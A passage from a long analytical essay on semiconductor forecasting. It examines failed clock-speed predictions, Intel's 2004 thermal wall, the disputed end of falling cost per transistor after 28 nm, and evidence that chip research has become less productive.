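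His reason seems to have been an embarrassingly low earlier forecast of clock speed. In 1989 Intel had predicted that the processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and a clock of more than 250 MHz. The number of transistors was about right, but the Pentium 4 of 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the forecast. Gelsinger wrote that Intel had "clearly underestimated" what was possible, and he presented the new numbers as bold in the same spirit. He had still allowed for a considerable slowdown, since doubling every two years would have taken 1.5 GHz to 48 GHz by 2010.

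Other forecasts from the period made the same mistake. Intel (2001) announced experimental 20 nm transistors in June of that year and said they would lead to processors approaching 20 GHz, at less than one volt, in about 2007. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* records a forecast of 10 GHz by 2005, also below one volt. The book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz within five years.

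| Forecast | Clock speed forecast | Intel's fastest desktop chip in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Intel in 1989, for 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Intel around 2000, for 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2007 | 6.7 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Intel in June 2001, for about 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger in 2001, for 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |

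John Clark made the argument from failed predictions at the time. He welcomed news of the 20 nm transistors on a mailing list with a short history of limits that had not held. Moore had said in 1993 that 0.25 micrometres might be the limit, and two years before the announcement Intel scientists had expected a marked slowdown after 0.13 micrometres. Clark was right that transistors would keep shrinking, but the clock speed predicted in the announcement was about five times too high.

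### The roadmap's targets

The industry's shared roadmap carried more authority than any one company's forecast. Its 2001 edition, in the table that Kahng (2002) reproduced, projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. This was a doubling about every three and a half years, slower than in the 1990s but with no plateau.

The roadmap did well for three years. It predicted 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel reached 3.8 GHz that autumn. The prediction was still almost exactly right when the trend was stopping.

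The roadmap's 2005 edition came out after Intel had cancelled its fastest designs, yet it still projected that clock speeds would grow about 17% a year until 2022, an increase of about fifteen times. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in a speech that July, an industry representative called the proposed edition "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures of scaling. In 2007 the roadmap finally cut the expected growth to about 8% a year, and Nickel found that the 2011 edition seemed to have cut it to about 4%.

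A chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used an earlier edition of the roadmap, from 2002, to project clock speeds to 2016. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that actual speeds fell far short of the projection.

Nickel was puzzled by the roadmap's reasoning. The roadmap had discussed leakage since at least 2001 and had listed several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, but it did not add the maximum power a chip can use to that list until 2007. Nickel asked people in the industry whether the earlier figures were failed predictions or merely ambitious targets that the roadmap kept until it had to drop them.

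The roadmap itself supports the second reading, since it stated that its figures were targets and that the industry did not necessarily have a sure way to reach them. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who helped to write it, describe it as an attempt by 839 experts to agree on what research the industry needed. But the foreword to the 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* says that the document "predicts the main trends" for fifteen years ahead, so readers could reasonably have taken it as a prediction.

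Only Robert Dennard answered the question directly. He said that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game, and that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

Nickel saw that a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that clock speeds will keep rising. If it tries and fails, it loses the cost of a design, but if it gives up and its rivals succeed, it may lose the market. It could reasonably plan for 10 GHz while expecting to fall short. An outsider who reads the plan as a forecast will be too optimistic, and a run of past successes will make the error harder to notice.

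### 2004

*Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported on 7 May 2004 that Intel was cancelling Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, its server equivalent. Ten days later, *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (MacDailyNews, 2004) quoted a New York Times report that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Intel moved its engineers to dual-core chips, which have two complete processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. The move brought the first of these chips forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Sun Microsystems had dropped one of its own processors for a multicore design a month earlier.

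Intel promised a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for the end of 2004, then for early 2005, and gave up in October 2004. "We can manufacture a 4GHz Pentium," a spokesman told Singer (2004), in *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, but the company needed more resources to do it in high volume. Transistors could therefore work at that speed, but Intel could not make and cool the chip at a price that ordinary customers would pay. It did not sell a desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz until ten years later.

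In the trade press, *Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004) explained that scaling had kept power per unit of area roughly constant until recently, "but no more".

The last Pentium 4 design, Prescott, closely matched the warnings. The hardware review site AnandTech reported in 2005 that Intel had expected the design to reach 5 GHz and its successors to come close to 10 GHz. After many revisions, it reached 3.8 GHz and used up to 115 watts. Estimates of the share of power lost to leakage ranged from 35% to 50%, and Borkar had said that lowering the voltage would stop being worthwhile at 50%.

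Clock speeds have risen slowly since then. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 can run at 6.2 GHz for short periods, and the fastest desktop chips of 2026 are probably close to that. An increase from 3.8 to 6.2 GHz in twenty years is about 2.5% a year, or one doubling every 28 years.

### More cores instead of faster ones

The industry had an alternative ready because the people who had given the warnings had also proposed one. Gelsinger's paper recommended putting several processors on a chip, letting each work on more than one task at a time, adding memory, and building special circuits for common jobs.

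The case for this rested partly on an observation by Fred Pollack, also of Intel, that doubling the logic in a processor makes it only about 40% faster, a factor of roughly the square root of two. Borkar estimated that using the same transistors for two smaller processors could give 70–80% more performance.

The other part comes from the formula for power. Borkar imagined replacing one block of logic with two copies, each running at half the speed and half the voltage. Together they do as much work as the original. Each copy uses (1/2)² × 1/2, or an eighth, of the original power, so the pair uses a quarter. The pair takes up twice the area, but Moore's law was making chip area cheap.

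This example is rather generous, because its power savings come from lowering the voltage, and leakage limits how far the voltage can drop. If the voltage stays the same, two copies at half speed use as much power as one at full speed. Real designs fell between these two cases.

A second processor also helps only if it has work to do. Suppose a tenth of a program's work consists of steps that must each wait for the one before. With n cores, the program takes 1/10 + (9/10)/n of its original time. Four cores make it about three times as fast, and a thousand make it just under ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Borkar's 2003 article acknowledged that software was the biggest challenge. AnandTech was more sceptical, pointing out that a wide variety of programs had got the 40% gain from a more complex single processor without any special work, while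 only a few would easily get the 70–80% gain.

### Did the wall fall?

Defenders of Moore's law are right that none of this refutes it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Law of Continuing Returns*, by April 2005 Intel was preparing a server chip with 1.7 billion transistors. Gelsinger had predicted a billion in 2010. timschmidt, a forum commenter, argued in December 2025 that the extra transistors had gone into larger memories, more elaborate cores and highly parallel processors such as graphics chips, and that Moore had "been with us the whole time".

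Computing work that is easy to split into parallel parts has become much faster. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, runs at about 1.4 GHz, well under half the clock speed of the last Pentium 4, but it does far more arithmetic because thousands of small units work at once. Some graphics chips had already passed a trillion arithmetic operations a second by 2010, so even that part of Gelsinger's forecast came true in a sense, although Intel's ordinary processors had not reached that rate.

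Critics reply that this is not what people had been promised. Users had been getting faster computers without changing their programs, and these gains slowed sharply. On a standard test of integer arithmetic, the Pentium 4 improved by 108% between 2000 and 2002 but by only 43% over the next two and a half years, according to AnandTech's figures. In their textbook on computer architecture, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth of single-processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. Performance grew about ninefold between 2003 and 2017, compared with about 350-fold if the old rate had continued. In *Dennard scaling*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, jrincayc (2025) notes that hardware now goes out of date much more slowly as a result.

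Both sides are right about the quantity they chose, but they chose it at different times. Before 2004, Intel advertised its processors by clock speed, and Gelsinger gave a separate figure for it. Someone who had set the scoring rules in 2001 would have to record a correct warning about power and a missed limit on clock speed, both in the left-hand column of the four-cell table. Asking today only whether Moore's law continued leaves out both results.

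Gelsinger used the figure of 18 kilowatts in 2008 to show that the trends could not all continue, and one of them, the rise in clock speed, did stop. He never expected anyone to build such a chip. But because no processor used that much power in 2008, someone collecting failed predictions could easily count his warning as one.

The clock-speed limit refutes the strong form of the argument from failed obituaries, that predicted walls always fall. The limit has held for 22 years, and the people who predicted it were among the best informed in the industry.

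The moderate form does better, because under it a new alarm can be accepted if the reasons for it are better than those for the old ones. In 2001, microprocessor clock speeds had been growing for thirty years, so Lindy's law would have given that growth a 25% chance of ending within ten years with a = 1, or 44% with a = 2. The power calculation should have been decisive against odds of that size. It used measured trends and an undisputed formula, and the only way to avoid the limit was a much lower voltage, which would cause trouble according to Dennard's own paper.

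But even good reasons could look stale by then. Nickel found the same sentence in the 1995 and 2003 editions of a leading textbook on circuit design, which said that power was rapidly becoming the dominant concern and that "this time" no new technology seemed to be around the corner. A reader in 2003 could have dismissed the warning because clock speeds had risen more than tenfold since the 1995 edition, but it proved correct within about a year.

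The words "this time" refer to an earlier escape. According to Gelsinger's paper, clock speeds had also flattened in the mid-1980s. They began rising quickly again when the industry moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses very little power except when it switches. This was the kind of replacement that Mayberry and Kurzweil describe. It did not happen again after 2004, which is awkward for the causal form of the argument.

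AnandTech predicted in 2005 that new materials would reduce leakage to a nuisance, and it was largely right. Hafnium insulation and fin transistors let chipmakers keep adding transistors, but they did not bring back the earlier growth in clock speed. One likely reason is that another material could replace the thinning silicon dioxide in the gate insulation, whereas leakage below the threshold voltage depends on the temperature of the electrons and affects every conventional transistor at room temperature.

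Colder chips can run faster. Enthusiasts who cool processors with liquid helium have briefly passed 9 GHz, which is still less than half the lowest speed Gelsinger forecast for 2010.

By 2011 hardly any specialist doubted the limit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) devoted a chapter to how power was now limiting growth. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Borkar and Chien (2011) forecast that clock speeds would rise only slowly over the next two decades, with energy as the main constraint. They have been right for the first fifteen years, but forecasts like theirs rarely appear in lists of predictions about the end of Moore's law.

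## Whether the cost of a transistor stopped falling

Processor clock speeds are public, but chipmakers keep the cost of making a transistor secret. This makes it harder to tell whether another predicted limit, the end of the fall in cost per transistor, has arrived. The question matters for Moore's law because Moore framed his 1965 forecast in terms of cost.

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are now usually 300 mm across, and then cut the wafers up. Some of the chips have defects, and the share that work is the yield. So:

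cost per good transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield)

If yield stays the same, a new node that doubles density and raises the cost of a wafer by 20% reduces the cost per transistor to 1.2/2, or 0.6 times what it was. A node that raises density by only 30% and the cost of a wafer by 35% still makes transistors smaller, but it increases the cost of each one to 1.35/1.3, or about 1.04 times what it was.

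For decades the industry's figures looked like the first example. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) explains why. Each new node made wafers more expensive to process, but chipmakers periodically moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per unit of area back down. Over the long run that cost rose only slowly. If the cost per unit of area is constant, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year when density doubles every three years, and by almost 30% a year when it doubles every two years, as it did from the mid-1990s.

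The last move to larger wafers, from 200 to 300 mm, came around 2002. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers by the 22 nm node, but it adopted that node in 2012 without them, and they have still not arrived.

### Printing the same layer twice

Lithography, one step in making a wafer, became much more expensive just as the larger wafers failed to appear. The lithography machines of the time used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and could not print lines less than about 80 nm apart in one exposure. To print lines closer together, engineers used double patterning, in which they split a layer's pattern between two masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and exposed the wafer twice. SemiWiki pointed out that each layer made this way goes through the machine twice and also repeats all the steps that accompany an exposure. Nenni (2012), in *NVIDIA Claims TSMC 20nm will not Scale?*, estimated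 that a set of masks would cost at least $5 million at the 20 nm node, compared with $3 million at 28 nm.

The wiring also became more complex. *Intel 2014 Investor Meeting and 14nm Status* (Jones, 2014) reported that Intel's 14 nm chips had 13 metal layers, up from nine at 22 nm, and that eight of the 13 probably needed double patterning. William Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, said at a 2016 conference that new materials and a growing number of steps were raising the cost per unit of wafer area, and that this cost had recently begun to rise faster.

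Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can replace several. TSMC began using it in mass production in 2019. This removed some of the repeated steps, but the machines cost far more than the ones they replaced, and wafers did not become cheaper.

### The 28 nm prediction

Chip buyers were the first to complain in public. In November 2011 Nvidia, which designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, told an industry conference that moving from 28 nm to 20 nm would save almost nothing per transistor. AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom made similar complaints over the next few years. According to Flamm, Nvidia and AMD also skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics processors and stayed at 28 nm for five years. That is stronger evidence than the complaints alone, because customers always have a reason to complain about prices.

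In March 2014, Zvi Or-Bach wrote in *28 nm* that Moore's law had already ended, and that 28 nm was its last node. Most people who predicted its end at that time expected it at 7 nm, in about 2020. He wrote that chipmakers could still make transistors smaller, but not cheaper, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more at a newer node.

Or-Bach argued that rising wafer prices were cancelling the gains in density, and that much of a chip would hardly shrink anyway. In a typical chip that combined a processor with other functions, SRAM took up more than 65% of the area, and circuits for input, output and analog signals took up more than 10%. From 28 nm to the 16 or 14 nm node, logic could become about four times as dense, but fast SRAM only about 1.1 times. If the input, output and analog circuits did not shrink at all, the chip would still need

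0.65/1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25/4 = 0.75

of its old area. A wafer price increase of more than a third would then wipe out the saving.

The SRAM figure was the weakest part of this. Holt (2014) told Intel's investors that the company's 14 nm memory cell had 0.54 times the area of its 22 nm cell. A chip whose memory shrinks that much saves much more.

Or-Bach also had a commercial interest in his forecast. He ran MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways to build transistors in stacked layers, and his article ended by recommending this as the alternative to smaller nodes. He was also quick to declare the forecast correct. In September 2014, *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014) said that the change was no longer a matter of prediction, although the claim now covered "most designs". Two years later, *28nm Was Last Node of Moore's Law* (Or-Bach, 2016) declared it confirmed, based on a slide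 from Samsung.

But some of the support came from people with the opposite interest. Flamm quotes a marketing director at Samsung's contract manufacturing business, which was selling 14 nm chips, as saying in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

Jones, a chip-cost analyst, disagreed with the pessimists at the time. He thought that contract manufacturers' costs per chip were still falling at 20 nm, though more slowly, and that the fall would be minimal at best at 16 and 14 nm. He expected costs to fall substantially again at 10 nm, because TSMC had promised 2.2 times the density and he thought wafer costs would rise much less.

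In December 2023 Milind Shah of Google taught part of a short course at IEDM, a leading conference on transistors. According to one of his slides, cost scaling of 0.7 times per node had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". The cost of a transistor falls to 0.7 times its previous level if density doubles and a wafer costs 40% more. Six such steps, from 28 nm to 3 nm through 20, 16, 10, 7 and 5 nm, would have cut the cost of a transistor to 12% of its 28 nm level. Shah's chart gives the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the chart as flat or even rising.

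Or-Bach wrote the article that reported Shah's slide as a validation of Or-Bach's forecast, and referred to himself in the third person. The Tom's Hardware story relied on that article, so the two reports are one piece of evidence. Shah's employer designs its own chips, and neither article mentions it having a stake in MonolithIC 3D's success. But they don't explain how Shah calculated the costs, or whether they were a manufacturer's costs or the prices that a customer like Google pays.

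Eben Upton, who created the cheap Raspberry Pi computer, told Tom's Hardware in 2019 that transistors cost least at 28 nm and probably would for the foreseeable future. The Raspberry Pi 5 of 2023 nevertheless moved to 16 nm, which gave it more speed for the power it used.

### Intel's figures

The main evidence against a stall came from Intel. Charts in its investor presentations split the cost of a transistor into the cost per square millimetre of wafer and the area each transistor takes up. Holt titled the charts "Cost Reduction On Track". They had no dollar figures, so Flamm measured the points on the 2015 version to recover the relative values.

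| Node | Year of first product | Cost per mm² of wafer | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Intel agreed with its critics that wafers were getting more expensive. The cost per square millimetre rose 29% between 22 and 14 nm, the largest jump in the table. But Intel said it had also more than doubled the density, so the cost of a transistor fell by 38%. If Intel was right, the decline sped up at the point where Nvidia and Or-Bach said it had stopped.

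Flamm had several reasons to doubt the table. The area per transistor shrinks by 38% at each of the first five steps, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. Intel had also given investors different figures three years earlier. Flamm (2017), a draft of the same paper, compares the two versions. In the 2012 version, the cost of a transistor fell ninefold between 90 and 22 nm, and the annual decline had recently slowed from about 30% to 18%. In the 2015 version, the cost fell only fourfold over the same nodes, with no slowdown.

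Flamm thinks Intel probably changed how it measured transistor density. It had once divided the number of transistors on a real processor by the processor's area, but later it seems to have used the density of an ideal layout, which leaves out the gaps designers need for wiring. SemiWiki was baffled that Intel's charts showed cost per transistor falling in a straight line from 65 nm to a forecast for 10 nm, although 65 nm needed no double patterning and 10 nm would need a great deal.

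The forecasts in the charts were wrong about timing, even if they were right about cost. The 2015 version put the cost of a transistor at 10 nm about 41% below its cost at 14 nm. In 2017 Intel was still saying that costs would beat the historical trend at 10, 7 and 5 nm, in charts with no scale on the vertical axis (EEJournal, 2017). But Intel did not ship 10 nm processors in large numbers until 2019, five years after 14 nm. A fall of 41% over five years is about 10% a year, compared with 23% a year if 10 nm had arrived in two years.

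### Masks and designs

Intel and its critics could both have been right about 14 nm, because the critics were often counting more than the cost of processing a wafer. A company that designs a chip must also pay for a set of masks, which costs the same however many wafers it orders. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at 130 nm, and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm.

If a mask set costs $14 million, it adds $2,800 per wafer when used for 5,000 wafers, but only $28 when used for 500,000. This is on top of a processing cost that Flamm puts at roughly $6,000 to $10,000 per wafer. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 and made scores of models from a single design, so its mask cost per chip was very low. For a smaller company using the same node, transistors could easily have become more expensive.

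Design costs are also spread over the chips a company sells. Flamm quotes an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at the 16 or 14 nm node. The higher figure comes to $270 a chip for a company that sells a million of them and $2.70 for one that sells a hundred million. Charts in which costs rose after 28 nm probably included masks and design, while Intel's did not. But the cost of a design, unlike the cost of processing a transistor, had been rising for years before 28 nm, so it cannot be used to show whether a falling trend ended there.

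### What a dollar of processor buys

Economists instead measured what customers paid. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares the official US price index for microprocessors with the paper's own index. Between 2009 and 2013, the official index fell by 6% a year, while the paper's index fell by 42% a year.

The official index tracks the price of each processor model separately from one period to the next. Suppose a processor sells for $300, and a year later the manufacturer introduces one that is 40% faster, also for $300, without cutting the price of the old one. The index records no change, because neither model's price has changed. But the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by 29%, to 1/1.4 of what it was.

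Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the prices of fairly new models to estimate how price depends on a processor's score in a standard speed test. They then calculated how much the price of a given score had changed from year to year.

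A rougher calculation supports the same conclusion. In their data, the list prices of newly introduced processors fell by 11% a year, and performance rose by about 29% a year after 2004. Dividing 0.89 by 1.29 gives 0.69, so the price of a given level of performance fell by 31% a year. That is less than 42%, but about five times the official figure.

Flamm built similar indexes and got a very different result, a fall of less than 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He used features such as clock speed and the amount of memory on the chip instead of test scores. Byrne and colleagues object that clock speed had stalled while Intel improved performance in other ways, so an index that relies on clock speed misses the improvement. Flamm replies that a few well-chosen features predict the test scores almost perfectly, and that these features also affect what a chip costs to make, which test scores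 don't necessarily do.

They also disagree about discounts. Byrne and colleagues ignored the list prices of older models because they suspected Intel was quietly selling those models for less. If hidden discounts on ageing models had begun around 2006, retail prices should have started to drift away from Intel's list prices, but Flamm found no such change in 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 processors. Large computer makers may still have got discounts that never reached the shops.

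Byrne and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about performance, because users pay for speed, not clock rates. But their index measures the list price of performance, which can fall for many reasons besides cheaper transistors, including better design and smaller profits. The index can refute the claim that processors stopped improving for their price around 2010. But it ends in 2013, when Intel's newest node was 22 nm, so it provides almost no evidence on Or-Bach's claim about what happened afterwards.

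Another Tom's Hardware reader, refillable, made a more recent comparison. Intel's Core i7-2700K of 2011 had 995 million transistors and cost about $450 in today's money. The Core i7-14700K of 2023 has an estimated 14 billion and cost $420. That is 15 times as many transistors per dollar in twelve years, so the price per transistor fell by about 20% a year, the bottom of Flamm's range for the good years of Moore's law. The 2023 transistor count is a guess, Intel's profit margins shrank a great deal over the period, and silicon is only part of the cost of a boxed processor. Still, the example is evidence against the claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper for shoppers after 28 nm.

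### Wafer prices in 2026

For TSMC's chips, the best public evidence of what a transistor costs is leaked wafer prices. In October 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* described two conflicting reports. In one, a 3 nm wafer cost about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer cost at least 50% more, or about $30,000 and up. In the other, a 3 nm wafer cost $25,000 to $27,000 and a 2 nm wafer cost about $30,000. The reports differ mainly on the price of a 3 nm wafer.

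Comparing 2 nm with 5 nm avoids the dispute. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, a 2 nm wafer costs about twice as much as a 5 nm wafer, which implies about $15,000 for 5 nm. TechSpot gives a price of about $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014.

These prices can be combined with the densities given earlier for TSMC's recent nodes. Two large Nvidia processors give a realistic increase in density for the step from 28 to 5 nm. The GK110 of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors in 551 square millimetres at 28 nm. The H100 of 2022, made at a version of the 5 nm node, had 80 billion in 814 square millimetres, making it 7.6 times as dense.

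| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm to 5 nm, Nvidia processors | 5 times | 7.6 times | 0.66 times |
| 5 nm to 2 nm, typical mix of circuits | 2 times | 1.55 times | 1.29 times |
| 5 nm to 2 nm, logic only | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.18 times |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, if 3 nm costs $20,000 | 1.5 times | 1.15 times | 1.30 times |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, if 3 nm costs $25,000–27,000 | 1.11–1.20 times | 1.15 times | 0.97–1.04 times |

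The table assumes equal yields and ignores inflation. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall from 28 to 5 nm somewhat larger. Even so, the price after five nodes was 0.66, far above the 0.17 it would have reached if each node had multiplied it by 0.7. From 5 to 2 nm, the price of a transistor rose. A higher estimate of the density gain would not change the result much. Live in the Future (2026), a less reliable source, gives a gain of 15–23% from 3 to 2 nm. With a gain of 23%, the two reports imply a price between 0.90 and 1.22 times the 3 nm price.

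Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst, reached a similar conclusion in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) with a more detailed model that allows for defects in very large chips. In his model, the cost of a billion transistors on a big AI processor rises from about $5.40 at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm. Bajarin, who sells the full version of the model, is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the amounts. He thinks the cost was roughly flat for several nodes before it began to rise.

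However, the price TSMC charges its customers includes its profit, so it can rise even when manufacturing costs don't. A wafer that costs $12,000 to make sells for $24,000 if half the price is profit before overheads, and for $30,000, a quarter more, if 60% is. Demand for AI chips has been pushing prices up. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) attributed an expected increase in the second half of the year to a shortage of capacity. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reported plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by a further 5–10% in 2027, plus 10–15% for customers who want extra capacity for AI and similar chips. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of price increases.

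Such an increase doesn't change the number of transistors on a 3 nm wafer. The rise from 5 to 2 nm in the table is therefore partly due to a shortage, like the rise in memory prices, and could partly reverse. Only TSMC knows how much of the rise comes from manufacturing costs.

Customers keep paying because newer chips also save electricity. An AI processor that draws one kilowatt continuously uses about $3,500 of electricity in five years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. TSMC says that its 2 nm node needs 25–30% less power than 3 nm at the same speed, which would save at least $875. A wafer holds about 60 chips of 800 square millimetres. If half of them work, an extra $10,000 on the price of the wafer adds about $330 to each working chip, so the buyer saves money overall despite paying more per transistor. Bajarin reports that buyers of AI systems now compare the work they get per watt and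 per dollar instead of the cost per transistor.

### Smaller but not cheaper

In October 2025, G. Dan Hutcheson, until then a committed supporter of the argument from failed obituaries, announced that Moore's law was dead. He had previously put his record against predictions of "Moore's Wall" at 38 to 0. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025), he wrote that the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than density because the manufacturing process keeps getting more complex, as in the example of density rising 30% while a wafer costs 35% more. Hutcheson had championed the law for more than forty years and works for a company that studies chip costs in detail, so he was well informed and had strong reason to resist the conclusion.

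He thinks only one part of Moore's law has ended, the use of smaller transistors to lower cost. He predicts a new Moore's law that will use smaller transistors and new materials to raise value. But he gives no rate for the increase in value, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the new law had failed.

Or-Bach's prediction came true in part, and later than he said. For TSMC's customers, the steady fall in transistor cost of about 30% per node ended around 28 nm, which was a sharp slowdown. But transistors probably kept getting a little cheaper until about 5 nm, and only since then have they clearly become more expensive to buy. His further claim, that most chips would cost more if their makers moved to a newer node, was right mainly for companies that sell too few chips to spread the cost of masks and design. Intel may have avoided the slowdown until 14 nm, but its own charts are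 too inconsistent to be sure. Or-Bach made no forecast about price-performance, which kept improving.

The evidence that transistors stopped getting cheaper is weaker than the evidence for a limit on clock speed, because it relies on leaked prices and unlabelled charts. But Moore wrote about cost per component in 1965, so this limit has a better claim than most to be called the end of his law.

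## The rising cost of getting past each limit

After engineers get past one limit, the next often costs more to overcome. They usually try the cheapest remedy first, and the remaining ones tend to need more research and more expensive machines. A chipmaker spends much of this money years before it sells the first chip of a new node, so the cost of a transistor only partly reflects this spending.

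### Eighteen times the researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the research part of the bill in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from an equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For Moore's law they use a steady growth rate of 35% a year, which doubles transistor counts every two years when compounded continuously. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If that were true of chips, a fixed number of researchers could keep transistor counts doubling at the same rate forever, and twice as many researchers would double the growth rate.

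Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe how they counted the researchers in the working-paper version (2017). They added up each year's research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of the money went on equipment and materials. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned chips.

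By this count, the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts grew at a steady rate, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a fall of about 6.7% a year, which means the effort needed doubled roughly every ten years. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

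The extra 14% adds up. In the model Bloom and colleagues fit to their data, the growth rate is proportional to S/A^β, where S is the number of researchers, A is the transistor count and β measures how quickly research gets harder. For chips, β is about 0.2. The model implies that if S had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to eight.

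The β of 0.2 for chips is very low compared with 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Doubling the transistor count makes research about 13% less productive, whereas doubling corn yields would make it at least 95% less productive. Chip researchers have become less productive so quickly because they have doubled the transistor count so many times.

### Objections to the count

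The figure of 18 depends on which research is included. Bloom and colleagues got 8 when they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, and 26 with a broader definition. Using Intel alone gives 347, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

An analysis on the blog Nintil left out companies that design chips, on the suspicion that Intel's heavy spending was distorting the total. It kept only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work is closest to fitting more transistors into less space. Between 1995 and 2015, their spending rose 15-fold in dollars, and their effective number of researchers rose about eightfold. Nintil noted that the eightfold increase matched the lowest of the original estimates. But that estimate covers 43 years and this one only 20, so research effort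 was doubling every six or seven years, faster than in the main result. TSMC was still a young company in 1995, and some of the increase must reflect business it took from others.

Another complaint is that chip companies also research other things, such as power use and reliability. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this but doubts that it could explain the whole result. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. The share probably did fall, especially after 2004, when heat became the main constraint on processors. But if it fell by half, the amount of research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would still have risen ninefold.

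Some critics think percentage growth is the wrong measure. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and asks why it should be surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Each researcher adds far more transistors than one did in 1970. Clancy replies that the economic models under test predict steady percentage growth from a constant number of researchers, because researchers get better tools as the economy grows. Nintil concludes instead that the models are wrong and research is doing as well as it ever did. This dispute hardly matters for forecasting Moore's law, because a chipmaker needs to know what the next doubling will cost, and both sides accept that it will cost more than the last.

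The extra researchers may also be less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. If the same were true of chip researchers, the 18-fold rise would be about ninefold after adjusting for ability. This part of the decline should stop once the share of workers in research stops rising. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method already allows for talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to spending. That works within a single year, but may not if the ability of the average graduate, whose income they divide by, has changed too.

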